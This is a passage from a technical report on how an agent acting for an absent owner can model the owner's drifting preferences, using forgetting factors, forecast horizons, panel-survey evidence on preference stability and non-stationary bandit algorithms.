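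This trade-off makes a γ tuned during regular contact misleading in an absence. If drift adds q² a month and each monthly message has a noise variance of R, the best γ satisfies

q² = R(1 − γ)²/γ

With q² = 0.0132, the right γ is 0.95 for an owner who writes vaguely (R = 5) and 0.85 for one who writes clearly (R = 0.5), even though both owners change equally fast. If the agent keeps applying these factors after contact stops, the clear writer's evidence will lose 86% of its weight in a year and the vague writer's only 46%. The agent would do better to convert γ into drift on the day of last contact, using q² = (1/γ − 1)V, and hold that drift constant.

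The agent could also learn the discount from how well old evidence agrees with new. If it treats a₀ as unknown and gives it a prior of its own, it needs the normalized power prior:

joint prior for θ and a₀ = [(likelihood of the old data)^a₀ × initial prior for θ / c(a₀)] × prior for a₀

Here c(a₀) is the integral of (likelihood)^a₀ × initial prior over all values of θ. Without it, trivial differences in how the agent records the data would change the answer, a flaw that *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) points out in the original method. For example, the likelihood of eight choices of A and two of B is 45 times larger if the agent records only the totals than if it records the order, because 45 orders give those totals. This factor cancels out in ordinary Bayesian updating. Without c(a₀), however, it would become 45^a₀. Recording only the totals would then make full trust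 in the old data (a₀ = 1) look 45 times more plausible relative to no trust (a₀ = 0).

Even the normalized version learns a₀ asymmetrically. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that if the old and new data differ by any fixed amount, the estimate of a₀ falls to zero as both datasets grow, but if they agree perfectly, it doesn't rise to 1. With a uniform prior on a₀ and two datasets of equal size, their formula gives an average a₀ of only about 0.58, however much data there is. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) gives an example with two nearly identical estimates, 0.16 and 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.06. The posterior for a₀ was almost the same as it would be under perfect agreement, and it still discounted the old data. Shen and colleagues suggest choosing the prior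 on a₀ by first deciding how large a difference between old and new data would be tolerable.

Other methods adjust the discount continually. Masegosa and colleagues put a prior on the forgetting factor so it can fall when new data look unlike the old, which lets one method handle both gradual and abrupt change. *Learning and forgetting using reinforced Bayesian change detection* moves the agent's belief back towards its initial prior after a surprising observation. Kárný derives the weight by comparing the updated posterior with the fallback. In a simulation of a system whose rules kept changing, this gave an average prediction error of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a fixed weight of 0.5, though he notes that the fixed weight did better in some runs.

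Before an absence, the agent can also use its own records to test how heavily to discount old evidence. It can set aside everything it learned after some past date, predict the owner's later choices from what remains, and see which discount predicts those choices most accurately after gaps of three months, six months or a year.

If the agent is unsure of γ, it should average over the possible values, as it did for fickle and steady owners under the jump model. If γ is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.91, two-year-old evidence keeps 44% of its weight on average, compared with 29% if γ is known to be 0.95.

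## How long is an old estimate better than a general one?

An agent that loses touch with its owner can still estimate the owner's preferences from what it knows about people in general. It can fall back on this baseline however inaccurate its old estimate becomes. The forecast horizon is the time after which the old estimate is no longer usefully better than the baseline.

The idea comes from weather forecasting. A forecast for tomorrow relies on today's measurements, but a forecast for a day two months away is little better than knowing the usual weather for that date. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a study of monthly forecasts at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), puts the horizon at the point where forecasts are no longer more accurate than the historical distribution of weather. Ecologists use a looser definition. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples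 of its uses and determinants*, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015) choose a threshold for how good a forecast must be and look for the distance, in time or space, at which the average forecast falls below it. In one of their examples, the mix of birds in one part of North America is a good guide to the mix up to about 600 km away.

Economists need to know how far ahead their forecasts are worth publishing. Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, compares a forecast's errors with those of the long-run average:

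skill = 1 − (average squared error of the forecast) / (average squared error of the baseline)

A forecast's skill is 1 if it is perfect and zero if it is no better than the baseline. Galbraith found that economic growth forecasts lost their skill after about two quarters, while inflation forecasts kept some skill for 24 months in Canada and 40 months in the United States.

### A horizon for preferences

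Suppose owners' margins drift back towards the population average, and the variance of margins across the population stays at 1. If the agent knew its owner's margin exactly at last contact, the mean-reverting model gives it a variance of 1 − e^(−2κt) after t months. The baseline's average squared error is 1, so

skill after t months = e^(−2κt)

Skill is the share of the variation in owners' present margins that the old estimates explain. Galbraith's formula for a mean-reverting economic series reduces to the same expression when the forecaster knows the parameters. With κ = 0.05 per month, skill falls to 10% after about 23 months.

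The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and a different one gives a different horizon. *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (Galbraith and Tkacz, 2007) reports horizons at 10%, 5% and 2%. The table gives the owner's horizons at those thresholds and two stricter ones.

| Minimum skill | Horizon if the agent knew the margin exactly | Horizon if its standard deviation was 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 months | 4 months |
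| 20% | 16 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 23 months | 20 months |
| 5% | 30 months | 27 months |
| 2% | 39 months | 36 months |

*Calculated from the mean-reverting model with κ = 0.05 and a baseline variance of 1.*

As under a random walk, better information at the start helps little. Perfect knowledge adds less than three months at every threshold.

Weather is different, because much of the error in a forecast grows from small errors in the starting measurements. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used 2020 weather to work out in hindsight which starting conditions would have given a machine-learning model its best forecasts. Those conditions extended the forecast horizon well past the traditional limit of about two weeks, although nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. The horizon was 27.5 days if forecasts of one standard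 measure of air pressure patterns needed a correlation of 0.6 with what happened, and 33 days if they only had to be statistically distinguishable from ordinary forecasts. For the owner, a correlation of 0.6 means a skill of 36%, and the exact estimate stays at or above that level for ten months.

Petchey and colleagues suggest that researchers can set a threshold arbitrarily or take it from the performance of a simple statistical model, but that in practical work the people who will use the forecasts should set it. An agent's threshold should depend on how much harm its mistakes would do. Even a forecast with low skill can help an agent choose between two options. When two normally distributed quantities have means of zero and a correlation of ρ, they have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. After 23 months ρ is 0.32, so an agent that once knew its owner's margin exactly would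 still choose the right charity about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Skill can also be the same in very different situations. Suppose preferences jump instead of drifting, with a hazard of 0.05 per month, and each jump fully redraws the preference from the baseline. Skill again falls to 10% after 23 months, but there is still a 32% chance that the owner's preference hasn't changed.

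### Better than what?

The horizon depends just as much on the baseline. Suppose the owner's age, country and religion account for 40% of the variance in margins and never change, while the other 60% fades as before. The old estimate's skill never falls below 40% when compared with a baseline for all adults, but it falls to 10% after 23 months when compared with a baseline for people of the same age, country and religion. The agent's knowledge is the same in both cases, but the first measure of skill includes what the agent could have predicted from those three facts alone.

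An out-of-date baseline causes a similar problem. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that their horizons for inflation are probably too long if inflation settled around a new average during the years they studied. If charity A has gone out of fashion, a baseline built from ten years of donations will describe today's typical donor badly, which will make the old estimate look better than it should.

Under a random walk there is no long-run average to compare with. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, point out that the usual measure then approaches 1 as data accumulate, whether or not the forecast is any good. If every owner's margin follows a random walk with q = 0.3, the spread of the population widens along with the agent's uncertainty. Starting from a baseline variance of 1 and an agent's variance of 0.25, skill is

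0.75 / (1 + 0.09t)

and takes 72 months to fall to 10%. Breitung and Knüppel instead test whether a forecast can predict changes in such a series. By that standard the agent has no skill even on the first day, because a random walk is as likely to go up as down. The old estimate may still be an excellent guide to what the owner wants.

### When the horizon never arrives

In *What is predictability?*, the climate scientists Michael Tippett and Tim DelSole imagine someone who takes the same path on every morning walk. A friend could easily predict tomorrow's path, but a climate scientist would call the walk unpredictable unless they could forecast how it would differ from the usual path, which is their baseline. An agent's baseline is a typical person, so knowing its owner's habits counts as skill.

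If the owner's preferences return to a personal average, some of that skill is permanent. Suppose half of the variance in margins comes from lasting differences between people and half from temporary departures that fade with κ = 0.05. An agent that knows both its owner's average and the margin at last contact has a skill of

0.5 + 0.5e^(−2κt)

The agent's confidence in the old estimate is 55% after two years and never falls below 50%. The horizon is 16 months if the threshold is 60%, and infinite if the threshold is below 50%.

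An agent with only one exact reading can't tell how much of it was temporary. Its skill is (0.5 + 0.5e^(−κt))², which is 42% after two years and levels off at 25%. A longer record therefore doubles the skill that lasts. But very slow drift looks permanent in a record of only a few years, so an agent should be wary of concluding that its horizon is infinite.

### Why old evidence can't improve with age

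A general result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, underlies all these curves. It applies when the preference state is Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one, and no new evidence arrives. Under those conditions, the amount of information old evidence provides about the owner's present state can decrease over time but can't increase.

The inequality uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average:

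information(evidence; state now) ≤ information(evidence; earlier state)

Under the Markov assumption, anyone who already knew the earlier state would learn nothing more about the present one from the evidence. The evidence therefore contains exactly as much information about the two states together as about the earlier state alone. It can't contain more about the present state than about both, so it can't contain more about the present state than about the earlier one.

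An agent can still improve its estimate by rereading old messages if it missed something the first time. The inequality limits how much information the messages contain, and that limit never rises during an absence.

Losing information doesn't always make the agent less certain. Suppose a scandal at charity A has just split its donors, so that their margins have a variance of 4 instead of the usual 1. Feelings then settle with κ = 0.05. The agent's evidence about its owner reduces the variance from 4 to 2.

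| | At last contact | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Variance without the evidence | 4 | 1.90 |
| Variance with the evidence | 2 | 1.30 |
| Reduction due to the evidence | 50% | 32% |

The agent ends the year with a smaller variance than it started with, even though its evidence has become less informative. The extra certainty comes from the assumption that people calm down after a scandal.

The same can happen to confidence in a choice. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and each month 2% of those who prefer A switch to B while 8% of those who prefer B switch to A. An owner's mixed messages leave the agent 50% sure that the owner prefers A. After a year without contact, the agent should be 72% sure, because it is gradually replacing what it knew about this owner with what it knows about everyone.

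The inequality covers the whole preference state, but the agent may need only part of it. Suppose an owner has separate, lasting views about summer and winter appeals. Messages about winter appeals are of little help in predicting what the owner wants in July but become useful again in December. The agent has no more total information about the owner's preferences by then, but more of it is relevant to the decision. An agent that discarded the messages in July because they had stopped helping would not have them in December. Petchey and colleagues call periods like July forecast "blind-spots" and mention a study in which estimates of a population's risk of near-extinction were more certain for the near and distant future than for the time between.

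### Fading out an old estimate

In the mean-reverting model, an old estimate loses value gradually and does not become worthless at its horizon. The weight it deserves is the square root of its skill, so when skill has fallen to 10% after 23 months, the weight is still 32%. If the population average is zero and the owner's margin was 1, the best guess of the margin is then 0.32.

The table compares three ways of using an estimate that was exact at last contact.

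| Months since last contact | Keep it unchanged | Fade it into the baseline | Use only the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 24 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.90 | 0.998 | 1 |

*Average squared error, calculated with κ = 0.05 and a baseline variance of 1.*

After about 14 months, an agent that keeps its estimate unchanged does worse than one that knows nothing about its owner. Its error eventually approaches twice that agent's, because the owner's old and new departures from the average are unrelated and both add to the error. Weather forecasts show the same pattern. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth*, part of a guide for forecasters, explains that when a forecast assumes today's weather will continue, its error levels off well above that of a forecast based on the long-run average.

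As the best guess fades toward the population average, it can switch from one option to the other well before the old estimate loses its skill. If 80% of people prefer A (a population average of 0.84) but this owner preferred B by 1 at last contact, the best guess switches to A after about 16 months, when the estimate's general skill is still 21%.

If the agent knows κ, fading never does worse on average than using the baseline alone. If it has to estimate the parameters from limited data, its errors can outweigh the little information left in an old estimate. In one of Galbraith's simulations, forecasts twenty periods ahead had a skill of −0.9% when the forecaster had 100 past observations and −0.02% with 400. These losses are tiny, but at some point an agent may as well use the baseline alone.

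The baseline can still support a sensible plan. Tippett and DelSole describe someone in April planning a picnic for July 4. Weather models can't predict much about that day, but it rained on 33% of past July 4ths, which is enough reason to have an indoor backup.

An agent should also make clear when it is relying mostly on the baseline. Galbraith and Tkacz surveyed about eighty published forecasting studies and found that, for economic growth, the typical study looked further ahead than the horizon they had estimated. They suggest that anyone reporting such forecasts acknowledge how little information the forecasts contain. After two years, an agent in the mean-reverting example could tell a relative that its guess gives 30% weight to what the owner last wanted and 70% to what people usually want.

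### Finding the horizon from records

An agent that serves many owners could estimate a horizon by comparing answers that the same people gave at different times. Breitung and Knüppel developed two tests for economic forecasts that would suit this purpose. One compares the forecast's squared error with the variance of the outcomes, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. The researcher starts with the shortest gap between forecast and outcome and lengthens it until the test no longer detects any information in the forecast. They applied this method to professional forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area, and found that the forecasts were barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

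In simulations, the correlation test tended to be more reliable in small samples. But either test can miss weak skill when data are scarce, so an agent with records from only a few dozen owners would probably underestimate its horizon.

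## How fast do people's preferences change?

The examples so far have used invented rates, such as a drift of 0.3 or a hazard of 0.05 a month. To measure real rates, researchers must ask the same people the same questions more than once, and even then a different answer may reflect a mood or a careless reply. Most long-running studies of this kind follow broad traits and attitudes. Evidence about the everyday preferences that an assistant acts on is newer and covers much shorter periods.

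### Everyday preferences over two weeks

Li, Paranjape and colleagues (*HorizonBench*, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to get realistic rates of preference change for a test of AI assistants. They collected 83,024 ratings. In each survey, participants rated the same 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, including concrete ones, such as how spicy they liked their food, and values, such as helping people at a personal cost. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and named six of their preferences that it might affect. They rated those six before the experience and again at the next survey.

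Li and colleagues count an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of the 470 events that had happened or were underway changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

The result depends heavily on the three-point threshold. The table gives the rates for other thresholds, next to the rates from a simple model in which nobody's preferences change but each rating includes an independent random error. The error has a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, chosen to match the 17.5%.

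| Two to five of six ratings moved by at least | Share of events in the study | Share from noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2% |

*The last column is calculated from a normal model that ignores the ends of the scale.*

Random error of just over a point per rating could account for the headline figure but not for the whole pattern, because uniform noise would produce more small changes and fewer very large ones than the study found. The large changes are concentrated in a minority of events, which could mean that a few experiences really did change people or that a few participants were careless. Delayed and cancelled events, which Li and colleagues leave out of their main estimate, would make a natural comparison, because the planned experience can't have caused any change in their linked ratings.

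Even without noise, 17.5% would be a poor guide to how much preferences change in general. Participants picked the six preferences because they expected the event to affect those preferences. All but one of the 160 participants reported an age between 18 and 39, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The preferences of an older owner with a settled routine may change much less.

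Under strong assumptions, the study gives a rough hazard rate. In the events that counted, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved, so about 7.6% of all the linked preferences (0.175 × 2.61/6) made a large move. If all of these moves were real and lasting, and a new experience relevant to a given preference occurs once every two months, λ is about 0.04 a month and 62% of preferences survive a year. If such an experience occurs every two weeks, λ is 0.17 and only 13% survive. If it occurs once a year, 92% do. Noise and temporary moves make these hazards too high, while leaving out events where only one rating moved, or all six did, makes them too low. An agent would do better to use the 7.6% and count the relevant events in its owner's life than to use a monthly rate.

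### How measurement error imitates change

Psychologists measure stability with a retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's answers to the same question on two dates. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place relative to everyone else. If it is lower, some people may have changed, or the question may be a noisy measure of something fixed, and a single pair of surveys isn't enough to tell which.

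Comparing gaps of different lengths can, just as it separated moods from drift earlier, because only real change lowers the correlation further as the gap grows. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, built a model on this idea. It divides the differences between people into random error, a part that never changes and a part that does:

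retest correlation after t years = reliability × [(1 − c) + c × a^t]

Reliability is the share of the variance that isn't random error, c is the share of the reliable variance that can change, and a is the correlation of that changing part with itself one year later. The changing part behaves like the mean-reverting process, with a = e^(−κ) if κ is a yearly rate. The formula equals the reliability at a gap of zero and approaches reliability × (1 − c) as the gap grows.

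*Self‐esteem development during the transition to work* shows the same pattern in real data, though for self-esteem rather than a preference. It surveyed young people five times over 14 years. Their self-esteem in the first survey correlated at 0.58 with their self-esteem in the second, and at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.44 with the third, fourth and fifth. If change at a steady rate had caused the whole drop from 1 to 0.58, the correlation after 14 years would have been at most 0.15, even if the first two surveys were four years apart, the longest gap in the study. Much of the early drop must therefore have come from noise or short-lived ups and downs.

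An agent that ignored the reliability of measures could badly overestimate how fast people change. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, applied the same model to people's willingness to take risks. They combined data from 579,114 respondents on 358 measures, with up to 20 years between measurements. Average reliability was 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, 0.60 for questions about how often they do risky things, and only 0.25 for tasks in which people choose between gambles or inflate a simulated balloon that may burst.

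If a researcher gave people such a task twice, a year apart, and nobody's attitude to risk had changed, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores would still be only 0.25. A researcher who mistook that for a change in preferences would conclude that risk preferences have a half-life of six months.

Reliability also varied with the subject. Among questions about behavior, it was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical matters. Bagaïni and colleagues found some change and some long-term stability in all three kinds of measure, and people's answers to the questions about willingness were most stable in middle age. But different measures of risk preference correlated only weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average. If an agent learned its owner's attitude to risk from a questionnaire and checked it against the owner's bets later that afternoon, it could easily mistake a difference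 between the measures for a change in preference.

### A rough rate of mean reversion

Anusic and Schimmack estimate that 17% of the reliable variance in personality traits comes from influences that change over time, and the rest from stable ones. For life satisfaction, self-esteem and everyday emotions, the changing share is between 42% and 56%.

These shares matter more than the yearly rate of change. *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), an analysis of a large German household survey, puts the one-year stability of personality above 0.9. If we assume that it is exactly 0.9 and already free of noise, we can compare two explanations, one in which everything about a personality can change and one in which Anusic and Schimmack's 83% never does.

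| Years between surveys | Everything can change | 83% never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

*Correlation between a person's true position at the two dates, calculated from the formula above.*

If all preferences can change, the rate κ is about 0.009 a month, a half-life of six and a half years. If only 17% can change, κ for those is about 0.074 a month, a half-life of nine months. Despite the faster rate, far less changes in the long run in the second case, because the other 83% of preferences stay fixed.

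Suppose the owner's margin between the two charities behaved like a personality trait, with a population average of zero and a variance of 1, and the agent knew that the margin was exactly 1 at last contact. After five years, the chance that the owner prefers B would be 23% if all of the variance can change and 7% if 83% of it is permanent. If half of the variance could change, as with self-esteem, the chance would eventually level off at 28%. All three figures are more favorable than those in the earlier example with κ = 0.05 and no permanent part. But the calculation depends on the comparison with personality, and preferences between charities may be less stable.

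Estimating the permanent part takes many surveys. *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* points out that three aren't enough to separate it from the changing part, because three equally spaced surveys provide correlations at only two gaps, while the formula has three unknowns. Few personality studies have had even four surveys. An agent has the same problem with its own records. If its owner has answered a question only twice, the agent has learned almost nothing about how fast the answer changes.

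### Settled attitudes

Sociologists have used survey data to study whether changes in people's answers last. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one and adds something new, as in a random walk. In the settled dispositions model, each answer is a temporary departure from a fixed personal baseline.

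The models make different predictions about a third answer. Suppose an owner scores charity A at 6 in one survey and at 2 in the next. Under active updating, the best guess for the third score is 2, because the newest answer already contains everything useful in the older one. Under settled dispositions, both answers are equally good evidence about the baseline, so the best guess is 4 (before any adjustment towards the population average). Kiley and Vaisey estimate the weight on each earlier answer with

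expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

α and β are constants fitted to the data. A φ near 1 means that changes last, and a φ near 0.5 means that they don't.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Opinions on gay rights were among the exceptions. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people.

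In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalyzed the questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. Of the 536 datasets, 71% favored settled dispositions, 16% favored active updating, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favored updating in every group of respondents: whether people read a newspaper, whether they go to bars, and whether they have a gun at home. The gun result gives some support to the method, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Lasting change appeared in half of the datasets on religious behavior such as churchgoing, while about nine in ten datasets on gender roles and social trust favored settled dispositions.

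These results are hard to reconcile with the faster rates used earlier. If preferences were fully redrawn at a hazard of 0.05 a month, 70% of people's preferences would change between one survey and the next, and the second answer would predict the third far better than the first would. The answers to most of the questions show nothing close to this pattern.

The results also count against discounting old evidence by default. With a monthly forgetting factor of 0.95, the agent would give the two-year-old score of 6 only 29% as much weight as the new score of 2, and would estimate 2.9 instead of 4. If the owner's attitude is settled, discounting the old score loses information.

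However, the settled model also fits people whose answers are inconsistent, even nearly random, as long as they vary around a fixed baseline. The method can show whether enough people made lasting changes to be detected, but not how many did. Four years may also be too short to catch rare events. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that short surveys have made attitudes look stable, and that a growing number of longer ones show attitudes changing after major life transitions. Both results could be correct if most preferences stay the same for years and then change after a marriage or a new job, as the jump model with event-based hazards describes.

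That would also help reconcile the settled attitudes with the HorizonBench ratings. Li and colleagues looked at two-week changes in preferences that young adults had themselves linked to a new experience. Some of these changes may have faded a month later. Participants rated the preferences linked to earlier events again in later surveys, so the released data could show how many of the changes faded.

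### What people click on

An assistant usually has records of what its owner did but very few survey answers. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than a million social media events from 200 user histories, each covering 30 days. They extracted 1,554 sustained trajectories, each following one user's engagement with one category of content. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same category. Interest faded in 13% and grew in 8%, and 1% were short bursts.

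Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Amazon reviews of electronics, clothing and jewelry. In a typical month, 92% of the items were new to the user. The difference between a user's mix of product categories in one month and the next averaged 0.795, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Bae takes this as evidence that preferences drift constantly.

Neither figure measures how fast preferences change. Someone who has just bought headphones doesn't need another pair, so even a person with perfectly stable tastes would buy a different item each month. Small numbers of purchases also inflate the monthly comparison. Someone who always likes ten categories equally and buys one thing a month would score 1 in nine months out of ten, for an average of 0.9.

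The social media figure, by contrast, probably understates how much preferences change. A month is too short to capture most lasting changes. People can also engage only with what the platform shows them, and a feed that adapts to their clicks will show them more of the same. The profiling method also favors repetition, because it adds a long-term interest to a profile only after many separate events support it.

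Another problem with treating these histories as people is that the underlying dataset, to protect privacy, pools about ten real users with similar interests and draws each history from the pool. If one of the ten abruptly lost interest in cooking videos, the other nine users' activity would mostly hide the change.

In nearly 64% of the raw events, the user skipped a post. Jiang and colleagues count skips as evidence of dislike only when many similar ones occur close together, because a person may also skip a post when busy or distracted. Engagement can also be mistaken for approval. An owner who watches every video about a scandal at charity A may be about to stop donating to it.

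### Treatment wishes and relatives' guesses

Doctors face a similar problem to the agent's when patients can't speak for themselves. They often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, which works only if the patient's wishes have stayed much the same and the relative knows them.

In 2014, Auriemma and colleagues reviewed studies that had asked people about end-of-life treatment more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people were more consistent than older people without a serious illness, and wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. Some of the apparent changes will have been noise, as with any repeated question.

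Relatives' mistakes about what a patient wants seem to be a bigger problem than changes in the patient's preferences. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates, mostly relatives, tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

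The patients were still available to answer, so none of that error came from absence. In this report's terms, the surrogates' posteriors were already wide, or wrong, at last contact. An agent in that position would gain more from asking better questions before the principal leaves than from having a better model of drift.

What 68% accuracy shows about the surrogates' knowledge depends on how many patients would refuse the treatment. If patients split evenly between accepting and refusing, 68% is well above the 50% expected by chance. By the formula for matching signs used earlier, it is about as good as knowledge that was exact a year ago, with κ = 0.05. But if 80% of patients would refuse, two randomly chosen patients would also agree 68% of the time, and a surrogate who always predicted refusal would be right 80% of the time. Even then, a relative may know that a particular patient's preferences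 differ from the majority's.

### Do people foresee their own changes?

Before its owner leaves, an agent could ask how long the instructions will stay valid, but the owner may overestimate. The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argued that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more closely than they actually will, which they called projection bias. For example, someone who shops while hungry buys as if they will still be hungry tomorrow.

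Participants in the HorizonBench study predicted their own ratings for each later survey, which allows a direct test of projection bias. Li and colleagues expect this bias to make the predicted ratings change less over time than the actual ones.

Flat predictions aren't enough to show a bias, though. If preferences follow a random walk, the best forecast of a future rating is the current one, so a participant who predicted the same rating for all six later surveys could be forecasting as well as possible. Noise in the actual ratings would further widen the gap between predicted and actual change. To show that people mispredict their own preferences, researchers need changes whose direction people could have predicted, or a measure of how uncertain people were about their forecasts.

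The same difficulty affects the better-known "end of history illusion", which Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported in 2013 from surveys of more than 19,000 people. At every age, people said that they had changed more in the past decade than they expected to change in the next one. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results for personality with a separate survey that had followed people over about ten years, and concluded that the error lay mainly in people's predictions rather than in exaggerated memories of how much they had changed. The random-walk problem remains, because people can remember which way they changed but may not know which way they will change next. Their best guess about the future then looks like a prediction of no change.

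Another of their results is harder to explain away. Some people said they would pay an average of $80 to see a concert today by the musician who was their favorite ten years ago. Others said they would pay an average of $129 today for a ticket to see their current favorite in ten years. People who expected their tastes to change, even without knowing how, should have offered less for the later concert. The question was hypothetical, and people may simply have enjoyed imagining the show, but it is closer to an agent's situation than a personality questionnaire is. An owner who says that an instruction will hold for ten years may also be underestimating how much their preferences will change.

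## What do bandit algorithms say about when to look again?

If nobody knows how fast an owner's preferences will change, the agent has to keep checking them, and research on bandit problems deals with how often. In each round of a bandit problem, a decision-maker chooses one of several options, or arms, and sees only the reward from that arm. It must balance exploitation (choosing the arm that looks best) against exploration (trying other arms to learn about them). If rewards never change, exploration can taper off. If they do change, an arm that did badly last year may now be the best, and the decision-maker will find out only by trying it again.

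Researchers measure performance by regret, the reward lost compared with some benchmark. When rewards change, the usual benchmark is someone who always picks the arm that is best at that moment, and the measure is dynamic regret:

dynamic regret = ∑ (expected reward of the best arm now − expected reward of the chosen arm)

Dynamic regret is a sum over all rounds. If an agent pays charity A for twelve months, but the owner has preferred B by 0.5 for the last four, the dynamic regret is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

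### When an unseen option becomes suspicious

In *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, Slivkins and Upfal study arms whose expected rewards follow random walks between 0 and 1. An arm's expected reward typically moves by σ, its volatility, in each round. In the easier version of the problem, the algorithm sees an arm's exact expected reward whenever it plays that arm.

The algorithm plays the current leader at least every other round, so it always knows almost exactly how good the leader is. Suppose it last saw another arm t rounds ago, at a distance Δ below the leader's present level. Since then the arm has probably moved by no more than a small multiple of σ√t. The arm becomes "suspicious" once

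Δ ≤ cσ√t

where c sets how cautious the algorithm is. A new check therefore falls due after

t = (Δ/(cσ))²

With σ = 0.01 and c = 2, the algorithm should look again at an arm after 25 rounds if it was 0.1 behind, after 100 rounds if it was 0.2 behind, and after 400 rounds if it was 0.4 behind. Slivkins and Upfal's proof uses a larger c, which grows slowly as σ shrinks.

The rule also applies to the donation example, with the monthly drift q in place of σ. With q = 0.3 and c = 2, an agent that knew the owner's margin exactly should check again after 2.8 months if the margin was 1 and after 11 months if it was 2. At either date, the chance that the owner now prefers B is 2.3%. The agent can't observe the leader during an absence, but q already measures drift in the difference between the two charities.

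The rule relies on changes being small. If preferences jump, a large gap is little reason to put off checking an option, so all unseen options become worth rechecking at about the same time.

Dance and Silander (2017), in *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems*, prove a related result for an observer who wants to keep the posterior variance of a random walk low but is penalized for each observation. The best policy is to look whenever the variance passes a threshold. For an agent that knew the owner's margin exactly at last contact, a variance threshold of 1 would mean looking after about 11 months, whether the margin was 0.1 or 10. Slivkins and Upfal's rule depends on the margin because their algorithm has to choose an option, and uncertainty about an option far behind the best one rarely affects that choice.

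Slivkins and Upfal prove that with k arms, an algorithm can keep its average regret per round to order kσ², up to logarithmic factors, as long as k isn't too large. No algorithm can do much better. The chance that the two best arms are within about σ of each other is of order kσ. When they are that close, either could be ahead after the next move, and a wrong choice loses about σ, so the average loss per round is of order kσ².

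In the harder version, the algorithm sees only a noisy reward, such as whether one user clicked on an advertisement. The guarantee then weakens to order kσ, which is a hundred times larger when σ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. One look no longer shows how good an arm is, and the arm's average reward can change while the algorithm takes more looks. Slivkins and Upfal left open whether a better algorithm could close this gap.

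The paper also analyzes a simpler scheme that tries every arm, plays the best one for a fixed number of rounds and then starts again. Even when each try reveals an arm's exact expected reward, the scheme's regret is of order kσ rather than kσ². Making instructions expire every six months is similar, because the agent then rechecks strong and weak preferences equally often.

### Limiting the total amount of change

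Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, don't assume a random walk. Like Son and colleagues in their work on language-model training, they assume only a variation budget, V. Here it limits the total change over all rounds, counting the largest change in any arm each time. With K arms and T rounds, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee is of order

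(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

When rewards are fixed, the regret grows only with the square root of T.

A sketch of their argument, ignoring K, shows where the exponents come from. The T rounds are split into batches of D rounds, and at the start of each batch, one arm chosen at random becomes better than the rest by 1/√D. That advantage is too small for an algorithm to find reliably in D noisy rounds, so it loses about D × 1/√D = √D per batch, or about T/√D over all T/D batches. Shorter batches increase the loss, but the T/D changes of size 1/√D can't add up to more than the variation budget V. The shortest batches that fit the budget have D = (T/V)^(2/3), which makes the loss about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

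Their algorithm comes close to this limit by discarding everything it has learned and restarting at regular intervals. With two arms and 1,000 rounds, it restarts every 112 rounds when V = 1 and every 28 rounds when V = 8.

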